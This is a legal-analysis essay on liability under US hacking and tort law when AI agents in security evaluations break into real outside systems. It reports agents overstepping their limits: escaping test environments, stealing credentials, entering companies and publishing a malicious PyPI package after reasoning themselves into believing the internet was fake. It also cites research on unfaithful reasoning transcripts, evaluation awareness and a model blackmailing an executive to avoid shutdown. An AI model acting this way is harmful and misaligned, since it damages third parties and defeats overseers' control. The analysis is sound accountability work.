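The programmer mortoray (2026) takes the opposite view in a blog post, *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* The post argues that the break-ins were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, and that intent carries over when someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. Criminal law does have a doctrine of transferred intent, under which a person who shoots at one victim and kills another is still a murderer. But that doctrine applies because the original intent was already criminal. An evaluator that sends an agent against its own mock network intends something lawful, so it has no criminal intent to transfer.

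The argument is stronger if the evaluator aimed at an unauthorized target. If Irregular had chosen a stranger's live website for its exercise and the model had strayed from it into another stranger's website, Irregular's intent to hack only the first would not be a defence.

### A worm, a car and a dog

Cohen and colleagues offer two cases as guidance. The first is *United States v. Morris*, in which a graduate student released a self-copying program, or worm, that moved from machine to machine without further direction from him. The case shows that a person can intentionally access thousands of computers without choosing any of them individually, and that a break-in by autonomous software is still attributable to the software's author.

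The Morris case would be a strong precedent against someone who sent an agent to break into strangers' computers and was surprised by how many it reached, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines and only the scale of the damage was an accident. It is a weaker precedent for the tests of summer 2026, in which the evaluators meant the agents to attack mock systems, not strangers' computers. An agent that chooses a new target is also less like the worm, which followed the methods of entry that Morris had written into it.

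The second case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), was a civil suit over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a customer's car. A federal court in Georgia let the claim go forward, finding that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. This was an early ruling on whether the complaint was sufficient, so no jury had weighed the evidence. The case also has the same limitation as *Morris*, because Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars and didn't intend only the damage.

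Both cases therefore support the second half of Ballard Spahr's theory better than the first. They show that a defendant who deliberately enters a computer cannot escape liability by saying the harm was unplanned, as the text of (a)(5)(B) already makes clear.

The doctrine of innocent agency deals more directly with an actor who cannot be guilty. Suppose a woman falsely tells a child that a bicycle is hers and asks him to fetch it. If he believes her and takes it, the law treats her as the thief. A similar federal rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), makes a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" punishable as if she had done it herself. Voss gives the example of an owner who orders a dog to attack. The dog has no criminal intent, so the owner's intent counts instead.

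This would cover a malicious user of an AI agent. If she gives it the address of a real hospital, tells it the hospital is a simulation and orders it to break in, she is guilty because she knows the truth. The agent's honest mistake would be evidence of how she committed the crime, and it wouldn't excuse her any more than the child's mistake excuses the bicycle thief.

But the doctrine does not make an innocent owner guilty. If the dog slips its lead and bites somebody, its owner may have been careless, but did not order an attack. An evaluator that honestly believes its agent is working on a closed network is in much the same position. That would change if an engineer saw that the target was real and told the agent to continue, because a person who knew the facts would then have caused the next intrusion.

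Gaps in criminal liability are also less likely when the intermediary is human. If an honest manager sends a human tester to attack a mock network and the tester knowingly attacks a real company, the tester is the criminal. If the manager sends an AI agent instead, and it recognises the company as real and continues, there may be no person who both did the act and had the necessary intent.

Voss recalls the automated Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators found that the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. An AI agent that runs overnight may have no equivalent of the safety driver, whose duty was to watch the road.

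### If a company takes on the agent's intent, does it take on the mistake?

A company has no mind of its own either, so courts attribute its employees' intent to it. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), holding that the law could attribute to a railway the acts and intentions of employees who had arranged for it to pay illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under the federal rule that developed from that case, a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

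Under this rule, an employee's mistake can also protect the company. If a human tester at OpenAI had entered Hugging Face's servers because he honestly thought they were in scope, and the offence required him to know that they weren't, he would have committed no crime, so the company could not be guilty through him.

A prosecutor who extends the rule to agents would want to attribute the agent's purpose to the company, because no person meant to enter the victim's system. But the agent often also believed that it had permission or that the target did not exist. If the company takes on the agent's purpose, then to be consistent it should arguably take on the mistaken belief too. If it takes on neither, the agent's reasoning is evidence of what happened, but the defendant's guilt depends on what people at the company knew.

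The choice would have different effects in different incidents.

| Incident | If the agent's state of mind counts as the company's | If only people's states of mind count |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Intent to enter a company it recognised as real, but usually with a professed belief in authorization | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection |
| Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Intent to publish malicious code, but on what it called a fake internet | Same |
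| Early Opus 4.6 | Intent to break in, with no recorded thought about authorization | Same |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Intent to break in, with little sign of a belief in permission | Staff knew the safeguards were reduced, but apparently not that the agents had attacked |

Attribution could therefore help Anthropic answer a charge over Mythos 5 and hurt OpenAI over Hugging Face. The Opus 4.7 case falls between these two. The model usually claimed to be authorized but could never name anyone who had authorized it. A prosecutor would say the claim was insincere, as the government did about the doctors in *Ruan*. If the Act requires only intentional access, not intent to act without permission, a mistaken belief in authorization would not matter, and attribution would hurt Anthropic too.

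Voss cites Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston for an objection to any attribution, which is that models are neither people nor employees. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool supports this objection, because a tool such as a crowbar has no intentions and no beliefs about whether the owner agreed. *Amazon v. Perplexity* wasn't about criminal intent, but a court that treats the agent as a tool when deciding who accessed the computer would need a good reason to treat it as having a mind when deciding whether the access was intentional.

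A court might attribute an agent's purpose to the company but not its mistake. The best argument for doing so is that companies often cause the mistakes. Anthropic's models, for example, read a prompt that wrongly said they had no internet access. It may seem unfair for a company to tell its agent that nothing is real and then benefit when the agent believes it. *The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that Voss and Patrice both discuss, gives this approach some theoretical support. It argues that the law has always used intent to decide who is responsible for what, rather than to describe what is happening in someone's head.

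A one-sided rule is hard to defend in a criminal case, though. If the company knew the prompt was false and used it to trick the agent into attacking a real target, the doctrine of innocent agency already applies to the company, and a court doesn't need to attribute any of the agent's thoughts to it. If the company wrote the false prompt by mistake, it may have been negligent. Attributing the agent's purpose to the company while ignoring the agent's mistake would treat that negligence as intent. Lenity also weighs against a court creating such a rule that Congress has not written.

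A company also cannot rely on the agent's mistaken belief while ignoring what its own employees knew. If a manager had watched Opus 4.7 and understood that the target company was real and had not agreed to the attack, the agent's belief that it was authorized would not protect her. She would be judged on her own knowledge, and under the *New York Central* rule that knowledge could be attributed to her employer.

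The most consistent approach is to attribute the agent's access to the evaluator, since the agent was its tool, and to look for intent in the evaluator's employees. This is how innocent agency works, and it means a court need not decide whether an AI system has a mind. The drawback is that a serious intrusion may involve no crime under the CFAA.

### What the company knew, and when

Knowledge within a company is often divided among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. By that logic, a court might find that a company knew it was attacking an outside system if one engineer knew the connection was open and another knew which addresses the agent was trying.

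Courts have been much more cautious about combining different employees' states of mind into an intention in the same way. Combining the employees' knowledge would not help a prosecutor either if none of them knew the crucial fact. Anthropic's records included the transcripts in which Opus 4.7 called the company real, but possessing a document is different from knowing what is in it. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had read the transcripts, or that Anthropic had deliberately avoided reading them.

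OpenAI may have had more warning than most. Voss points to a paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark in use when OpenAI's agents escaped. The paper appeared on 11 May, with sixteen authors from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It reported that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the model captured the other 90 through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to exploit. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual safety filters back on, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs and blocked every attempted exploit.

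Two months later, OpenAI ran its evaluation with weaker safeguards. The paper is useful evidence that agents take unplanned routes and that the filters worked. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected an attack on another company, because finding a different flaw in a practice target is much less extreme than breaking out of the test environment, stealing credentials and entering Hugging Face.

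Each later incident makes it harder for an evaluator to claim ignorance. By mid-October, mortoray could list break-ins by agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, including one at an Australian government health website. Calo says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". An evaluator that repeats the same set-up after reading about those cases is consciously taking a risk, which is the first part of recklessness. If it has no good reason to take that risk, it may be legally reckless.

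It is harder to say whether repetition could ever amount to intent. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company knew that rate, changed nothing and began another 100,000 similar runs, it should expect about four more with intrusions. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 98.6%, so the company would be almost certain that an agent would break into somebody's computer. This calculation is simplified, because four of the six runs hit the same company through the same faulty exercise.

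Criminal law usually treats practical certainty about a result as knowledge, but is less ready to do so when the certainty comes only from the scale of an activity. A construction firm that builds enough towers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but we don't say that the firm knowingly killed him. The CFAA's access offences are even harder to prove, because they require intent and not just knowledge. So although a record of earlier incidents is powerful evidence of recklessness, it probably isn't enough to prove an access offence unless someone also knew about the particular intrusion and let it continue.

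This affects the advice lawyers give. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risks, the containment measures and who approved it. They say this record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. But it can also prove that the company saw the danger, so it will help only if the precautions were reasonable and the staff took them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the Justice Department

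On 2 June, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without ...". This specifically includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

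Cohen and colleagues overstate what the order can do when they say that it and the July incidents together may expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but cannot remove the requirement of intent from a statute. The order covers only access that is already illegal. The verbs "utilizes" and "employing" also describe a criminal who uses an agent against a victim much better than an evaluator that loses control of its agent.

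The order may still matter in practice, because authorities decide whether to investigate long before anyone has to prove a case at trial. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. But Mills (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that nobody had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's agents, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

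The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December focuses on wilful participation and wilful blindness, which fits the view that intent must come from people. Under that guidance, a company that learns its agent is inside someone else's system and lets it continue would face far more legal risk than one that discovers the intrusion months later.

Congress could change this by making it a crime to run an agent with reckless disregard for the risk that it will break into other people's computers. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

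## How would a court judge whether the agent's belief was reasonable?

If a hacking offence requires intent on the part of a person, an agent's mistaken belief will seldom decide a prosecution. The belief is more likely to matter when a victim sues for negligence and argues that no reasonable person or machine would have thought the target was permitted. No American court appears to have set a standard for what a reasonable machine would believe, so a judge would first have to choose whom to compare the agent with.

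### A careful person, a careful agent or a careful company

The choice of comparison matters even in Brackett's case. A careful engineer reading the list would probably have paused at "Brackett Well Test", which looks like a business name. She could be forgiven for not opening all 41 accounts if each took ten minutes. A careful agent could have opened them all in seconds, so skipping the check looks worse by that comparison. The agent deserves more leeway on other points. The engineer may remember a call from Brackett's owner last month, whereas the agent has only its training, its instructions and what it looks up.

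A court could also disregard the agent's belief and ask whether a careful company would have let software delete accounts without a backup or a human's approval. The company might fall short of that standard even if the agent interpreted "our test accounts" sensibly.

Negligence law already adjusts its standard slightly to fit the defendant. Someone with special knowledge has to use it. A court compares a child with other children of the same age, but applies the adult standard if the child is doing something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving. An AI agent doing an engineer's job resembles a child who drives. On that view, the agent's shortcomings shouldn't lower the standard below the engineer's, and its speed may raise it.

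Judging an agent against "reasonable agents of its kind" would be risky, as *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, suggests. Menlove stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages, was warned repeatedly that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had used his own best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence, but the court held him to the care of an ordinary prudent man. A rule based on the agent's own kind could revive Menlove's argument. If a court compared Mythos 5 only with itself, its usual behaviour would set the standard, and in Anthropic's later simulation it usually did something severely harmful. The court would have to compare it with agents that careful people would trust with the job.

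### Reading an instruction as agency law would

The closest existing test comes from agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an American Law Institute summary of the case law, an agent has authority to do what the principal has asked for, expressly or by implication, and anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The limits depend on how the agent "reasonably understands" the principal's wishes. Open Casebook's *Agency*, which reprints the section, gives the example of an agent told to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

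Under the section, if the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test of reasonableness is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, given the facts the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. Brackett's full name was on the list, and the engineer was unlikely to want to destroy a paying customer's data, so a court would probably find the agent's reading unreasonable.

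Implied authority can still be surprisingly broad. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms on the packaging. The court cited a comment on section 2.02 of the Restatement and held the homeowners to those terms because accepting them was part of buying the shingles. By similar reasoning, an instruction to win a hacking exercise plainly covers installing a scanning tool, but it is much harder to argue that it covers opening an email account with an outside company.

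Section 2.02 cannot govern an AI agent directly, because only a person can be an agent in this legal sense. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's reporter, or lead drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that the common law treats a so-called electronic agent as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. She adds that a program's unexpected malfunction is unlike an employee's "frolic", the legal term for leaving work to pursue personal business, for which the employer isn't liable. On her account, a company cannot avoid responsibility for what its software did by saying that the software exceeded its authority.

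The section also concerns only what the principal wanted. It does not cover whether the owner of the target computer agreed, which is what a hacking victim would ask.

Agency law can still be useful as a model. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying it directly to software, but would use it as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They would enforce some limits through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Brackett's results would have survived if the database's interface had blocked the deletion of any paying customer's account, whatever the agent believed. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has largely neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. That gap matters for agents under test, because an agent trained to finish tasks has something like an interest in reading an ambiguous instruction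 in whichever way lets it finish. A loyal human agent would have to resist doing that.

### Proposals for agents that are not people

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should mostly disregard what the agent believed. Courts judge some human defendants by their actual state of mind in order to protect human freedom. A reporter who could be liable for every honest error about a senator would write less about senators, so a senator suing for defamation has to prove that the reporter knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Software has no freedom to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't inhibit it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to reasonable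 care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for recklessness or worse.

The presumption is more useful for judging consequences than circumstances. If an agent publishes a malicious package on the real PyPI, strangers will foreseeably install it, but if it does so in a sealed replica, nobody will. A court must decide which of the two the agent should have thought it was in before it can decide what was foreseeable, and the presumption doesn't help with that first decision.

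Ayres and Balkin's justification also weakens in a criminal court, where the defendant is a person or a company. The threat of prison can frighten a security engineer out of doing useful work, which it can't do to software. In *Ruan*, the Supreme Court refused to convict doctors by reference to a hypothetical reasonable doctor, and it is hard to see why an engineer should get less protection because her tool was an AI model. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is most convincing in the areas they work through, defamation and copyright, which are mostly civil matters.

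*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) favours considering the agent's purpose without treating the agent as a person. It proposes five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative the system showed, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to invite reliance, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. The answer can vary with the area of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one.

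The researchers tested persistence by having an agent try 50 times to build a small web server with a login system. It faced deliberate obstacles: missing software, blocked permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent never changed its goal, and when a method failed, it almost always tried a different one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, largely designed and ran the experiment, which illustrates the researchers' point about autonomy but is also a reason to want someone to repeat it.

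Courts infer purpose from that kind of persistence, but it reveals much less about whether someone was mistaken. A man who digs all afternoon through roots and rubble plainly means to dig, even if he wrongly thinks the garden is his. Mythos 5 showed enormous initiative and persistence in publishing its package, but none of the five factors covers what it believed PyPI was.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) comes closer to addressing belief. It would treat the goals a system's makers built it to pursue as evidence of intent, what the system could predict as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The treatment of foresight is the most original part. A drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable when its own trials predicted it, and the same would apply to a developer whose system logged a warning. Mythos 5's early note that publishing the package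 would be an attack on the real internet looks like such a warning.

The comparison with drug trials has a timing problem, because trials come before the sale, whereas Mythos 5 wrote its warning in the middle of the run, when nobody at Anthropic was reading. The warning could count as foresight by the company only if someone should have been monitoring the run, or if there was a later run. Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge that a model absorbed from its training data. That standard is too broad, because a large part of the internet, used as training data, describes almost every way of doing harm.

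Courts assess safeguards with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size (B < PL). The formula does not include the agent's belief. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. If an intrusion costs $50,000 on average, the expected loss is about $2 a run, or $300,000 overall. If checking the network connection first would have cost $10,000, failing to do so was careless under the formula.

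*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that imposes a design duty on developers rather than testing what a careful agent would believe. The paper argues that a court could not settle the question by examining the user's private intentions or the model's internal workings. Developers would instead have to build agents that describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, show how certain they are and what their sources are, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter without detection. A judge could verify these features by inspecting the product.

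The paper gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who in 2026 asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A confirmation step would have prevented this, even if the agent had reasonably understood his wishes.

The confirmation step would help less in a hacking test if the agent itself decides which actions are risky. An agent convinced that a package registry is fake would see no reason to ask before uploading to it. Software outside the agent could block every upload until a person approves it, but someone would then have to answer requests from thousands of long runs, and the paper acknowledges that people may start approving them out of habit.

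The agency-law test seems the most workable way to judge the belief itself. Under it, a court considers what a reasonable person would have believed in the agent's position, with the agent's information and ability to check. Courts have long experience with this test, and it doesn't excuse a model's mistakes because the model is bad. The other proposals are better at finding fault in the people behind the agent, largely because they depend less on what the agent believed.

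### Were the Claude models reasonable?

Suppose an army instructor tells a recruit that all the ammunition on an exercise is blank. The recruit can reasonably fire at a farmhouse window, but once the glass shatters, she can't reasonably fire again unless she has good reason to think somebody rigged the window to break.

The Claude models started out in the recruit's position. Their prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and their task was to break into another machine. Anthropic points out that hacking tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. A human contestant would have relied on the same assurance at first.

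Mythos 5 then saw a good deal of evidence that it was not in a simulation. To publish on PyPI it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It found no free phone service, tried several times without success to get money for a paid one, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. Anthropic concedes that a human participant who went to such lengths would probably have realized that the package was real. Somebody building a mock internet has little reason to make participants go through phone verification unrelated to the exercise.

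Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the internet was fake were better than others. The unfamiliar security certificates were real evidence, though misleading, because a closed network that imitates secure websites may need certificates from its own issuer. The date was not evidence, because people use a model for months or years after its training data end, so the model should expect a later date on a real computer. A human would never make this mistake, and a careful agent shouldn't either, since it can know how developers build and release models. Mythos 5's belief seems to have been unreasonable by the time it published the package, whether a court compares it with a human or with a careful agent.

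Opus 4.7's belief is harder to defend because the prompt said that everything in the exercise was simulated and offline, which would rule out a real company on the internet. Once the model recognised that the company was real, it had learned that the prompt was wrong and could no longer rely on it to determine what was permitted. The shared name might explain why the model looked at the company, but it doesn't justify continuing.

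The research model has the best case of the three. It tested its belief and dropped it after finding that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the challenge. But a replica of the whole internet was a very unlikely explanation for what it saw, and before it dropped that belief it had already read login details from an exposed debug page and attacked a real firm's application.

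Comparing Anthropic with a careful company gives the same answer for every model, since a careful company would have tested the connection before telling its models that there wasn't one. Under this comparison, the more reasonable the models' belief was, the more directly the harm traces back to a false prompt. If the belief was unreasonable, a court would look more at the models and how Anthropic trained them.

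Anthropic said in July that its models had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for simulations. It was a possible defendant when it said this, six days after it had found the intrusions, and "arguably" makes the claim tentative. The remark also covered three models whose beliefs differed a good deal. Under the federal rules of evidence, a victim could generally use Anthropic's statements against it, but Anthropic usually couldn't offer its own blog post to prove that what it wrote was true. A jury might therefore be more likely to hear the concession about a human participant than the phrase that favours the company.

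Anthropic's September reassessment, which found biased reasoning, weakens the phrase further. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats the reassessment as contradicting the July explanation, while The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for tests more than the models. Both readings can be right, because a false prompt can start a mistake that bad reasoning then prolongs.

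### What can a reasoning transcript prove?

A transcript is in some ways better evidence than a human witness. It records what the agent saw, in what order, and what it wrote before each action, without the distortions of memory. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements, probably would not apply, because federal appeals courts have held that a machine's output is not a person's statement. But the rule exists partly so that lawyers can test a statement by cross-examining the speaker, and there is good reason to want a transcript tested in a similar way.

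In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how completely models report their reasons. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorized access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

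These models are now well over a year old, and a quiz is very different from a hacking test. Still, the result suggests that a court should infer little from a transcript's silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some consideration influenced a model, and that the model would mention a real influence 25% of the time. If the transcript doesn't mention it, the probability that it had an influence falls only to about 43%. So early Opus 4.6's silence about whether it was authorized is weak evidence that nothing in the model registered the problem.

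A transcript can also contain reasons that the model came up with after reaching its conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues tested for this by asking models to compare two things, such as whether one was larger than the other, and separately asking the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. Stronger models can therefore be very consistent on simple factual questions, where they have nothing to gain from either answer.

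A transcript is more dependable when the model has to write out its steps to complete the task. Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks, where the written steps are part of the computation. Mythos 5 could hardly have planned its route through email providers and phone services without writing it down, but it could easily have concluded that the internet was fake without needing the reasons it wrote. A court could reasonably trust its transcript more about what it was trying to do than about why it thought this was acceptable.

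### Can models tell a test from the real world?

A claim that an agent mistook a real situation for a test is less plausible if models can usually tell the two apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

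That score measures how well a model ranks cases, not where it draws the line between tests and real situations, so a model can score well and still mistake far too many real situations for tests. Developers put models through many artificial tasks, so it would not be surprising if models tended to suspect a test. That tendency would make the agents' mistake more believable, and also easier for a developer to foresee.

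A model may behave very differently when it writes that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. In a hacking exercise, suspecting a test can have the opposite effect, because the test calls for breaking in. A lawyer can't assume that a model that thinks it is being tested will behave better or worse without looking at what the test rewards.

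Having all the transcripts doesn't settle the matter either. AISI had the records of all its own runs and still said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Was the mistake sincere?

Lawyers who suspect an excuse look for signs that it was made up after the decision. In employment cases, if an employer gives one reason for a dismissal in March and another in June, the jury may disbelieve both. A court can use an agent's transcript in the same way, to compare the reasons the agent gave from one action to the next.

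Mythos 5 does badly on that comparison. It concluded that the internet was fake only after writing that its plan would be wrong on a real one, and its early doubts faded as it worked. Anthropic also reports that when automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. An agent may sincerely hold a belief while explaining away every contrary fact, but a careful agent would notice that it had stopped testing the belief.

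Motivated reasoning does not prove insincerity, though, because people can talk themselves into things and really believe them. Morissette made $84 from the bomb casings he took, so he had a motive to think they were abandoned, but the Supreme Court still wanted a jury to decide whether he thought so. A defendant who has persuaded himself may escape a charge that requires knowledge, but not a negligence claim, because a careful person wouldn't have reasoned that way.

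A court hearing a negligence claim could therefore leave open whether Mythos 5 was pretending or had persuaded itself. That is fortunate, because the evidence on this question is the weakest. The model's internal activity offers the best chance of telling the two apart. Anthropic found signs of doubt there but considers them weak.

### Could a court run the agent again?

Researchers can return a model to the moment before it acted, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, a banner clearly refusing entry made the model much less likely to enter, which showed that the refusal affected its decision in that situation. No one can run this test on a human defendant, so few criminal trials have evidence this good about what would have changed the defendant's mind.

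Replays show what a model tends to do, which is different from what happened in the original run. The output is partly random, so a model that stops in a third of replays may have been close to stopping the first time, or far from it. A small number of replays also leaves the model's tendency uncertain. If a model continues in all of 20 replays, its true rate of stopping could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 replays without a stop.

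To replay an intrusion, the expert would need the same version of the model, the same prompt and tools, and a convincing copy of what the agent saw. The replay would have to be a simulation, because a court would be very unlikely to allow another attack on the real company. A model that behaves well in the simulation may have correctly detected that it was in a test. Whoever designs the replay also chooses which facts to change and which results to report. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge would ask whether the method was reliable and whether the expert had applied it reliably. Evidence from replays would be much stronger if both sides had agreed on the design before seeing any results.

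### Who holds the records?

The companies that a victim would sue usually hold the transcripts, and often the only copy of the model. Outsiders have so far got access by agreement. The review that Anthropic was discussing with METR in July was to include "sampling access", meaning that METR could run the models involved and collect their output. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A victim would need a court order instead, and the company would probably object that the material contains trade secrets. Only the developer could run the replay on an unreleased model, such as the one in Anthropic's third incident.

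Some scholars would count missing evidence against whoever controlled it. *Acting with AI* notes that leaving the main evidence with the most likely defendant creates a conflict of interest. It would let a court treat missing or selective logs as a sign of defective design, or shift the burden of proof. Gervais and Nay would allow a similar inference when a defendant controls a system but can't explain its behaviour. Their proposal is harder to justify because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model does what it does, so a company that kept and shared all its records would face the same inference as one that kept none.

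Both proposals go beyond current federal procedure. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule also covers only records that a party should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit, so it does not apply to a company that never logged its agent's reasoning.

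Brackett may soon find that the software company has a list of the commands its agent ran but only a summary of the agent's reasoning, because some developers don't show customers the full text. The developer may keep the full text for only a limited time, or not at all if the contract forbids it to keep customers' data. Brackett's lawyer should immediately write to both companies and tell them to preserve everything.

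## Is an honest mistake a defence when the victim sues?

Suppose the software company's preserved records show that the agent honestly mistook Brackett for a test account. How much that hurts Brackett's case depends on which claim it brings. An honest mistake is almost no defence to the old claims for interfering with property. In a negligence claim, the court looks mainly at how careful the company was. The mistake helps a defendant most in a civil claim under the CFAA, because the victim has to prove the same intent that a prosecutor would.

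### The dog that looked like a wolf

In the 1880s, hunters in Illinois shot a dog they mistook for a wolf. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), an appeals court upheld an award of $50, the value of the dog. The court said the hunters had to pay for their mistake even though they had acted in good faith.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, states the rule more generally. Under section 164, someone who deliberately walks onto another person's land is a trespasser even if she believed, however reasonably, that the land was hers or that the owner had agreed. Section 244 applies much the same rule to trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) and conversion (interference so serious that the defendant must pay the property's full value). The rule treats mistakes of law and mistakes of fact alike, so the victim's lawyer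 doesn't have to argue about which kind the agent made.

The rule is less harsh than it looks, because damages are not a punishment. The hunters and the dog's owner are both innocent, but one side has to bear the loss, and only the hunters chose to shoot.

Both sections make an exception where the owner caused the mistake. If a clinic labelled its live server "practice copy", it would probably have no claim against a visitor who treated it as one. The real company whose systems Opus 4.7 entered did nothing like that. It happened to share a name with an invented company, and the false statement about internet access came from the evaluators' prompt.

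Conversion originally protected tangible, movable property, but some courts have extended it to electronic property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a con man used a forged letter to get Network Solutions, which registered internet addresses, to hand over the name sex.com. The Ninth Circuit held that the rightful owner could sue Network Solutions for conversion, even though the forgery had fooled the company. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that electronic records can be converted too. Those decisions help Brackett, whose records are gone, but they help less when an agent only copies data, because the owner still has the original.

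For computers, the more usual claim is trespass to chattels, which requires actual harm. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He didn't breach any security barrier or slow down any machines. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled for him 4–3 because the emails had not impaired Intel's computers or its use of them. The time employees wasted reading the messages didn't count as harm to the computers. The court also thought it circular to treat the cost of blocking the emails as the harm that made them wrongful.

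Oddly, under *Hamidi*, an intruder that only reads data may escape this claim even if it harms the victim's business more than one that damages the system. Opus 4.7's deletion of the user account would probably support a claim, but its download of the email addresses might not, since the company still had them and its database still worked.

### Whose intent makes it a trespass?

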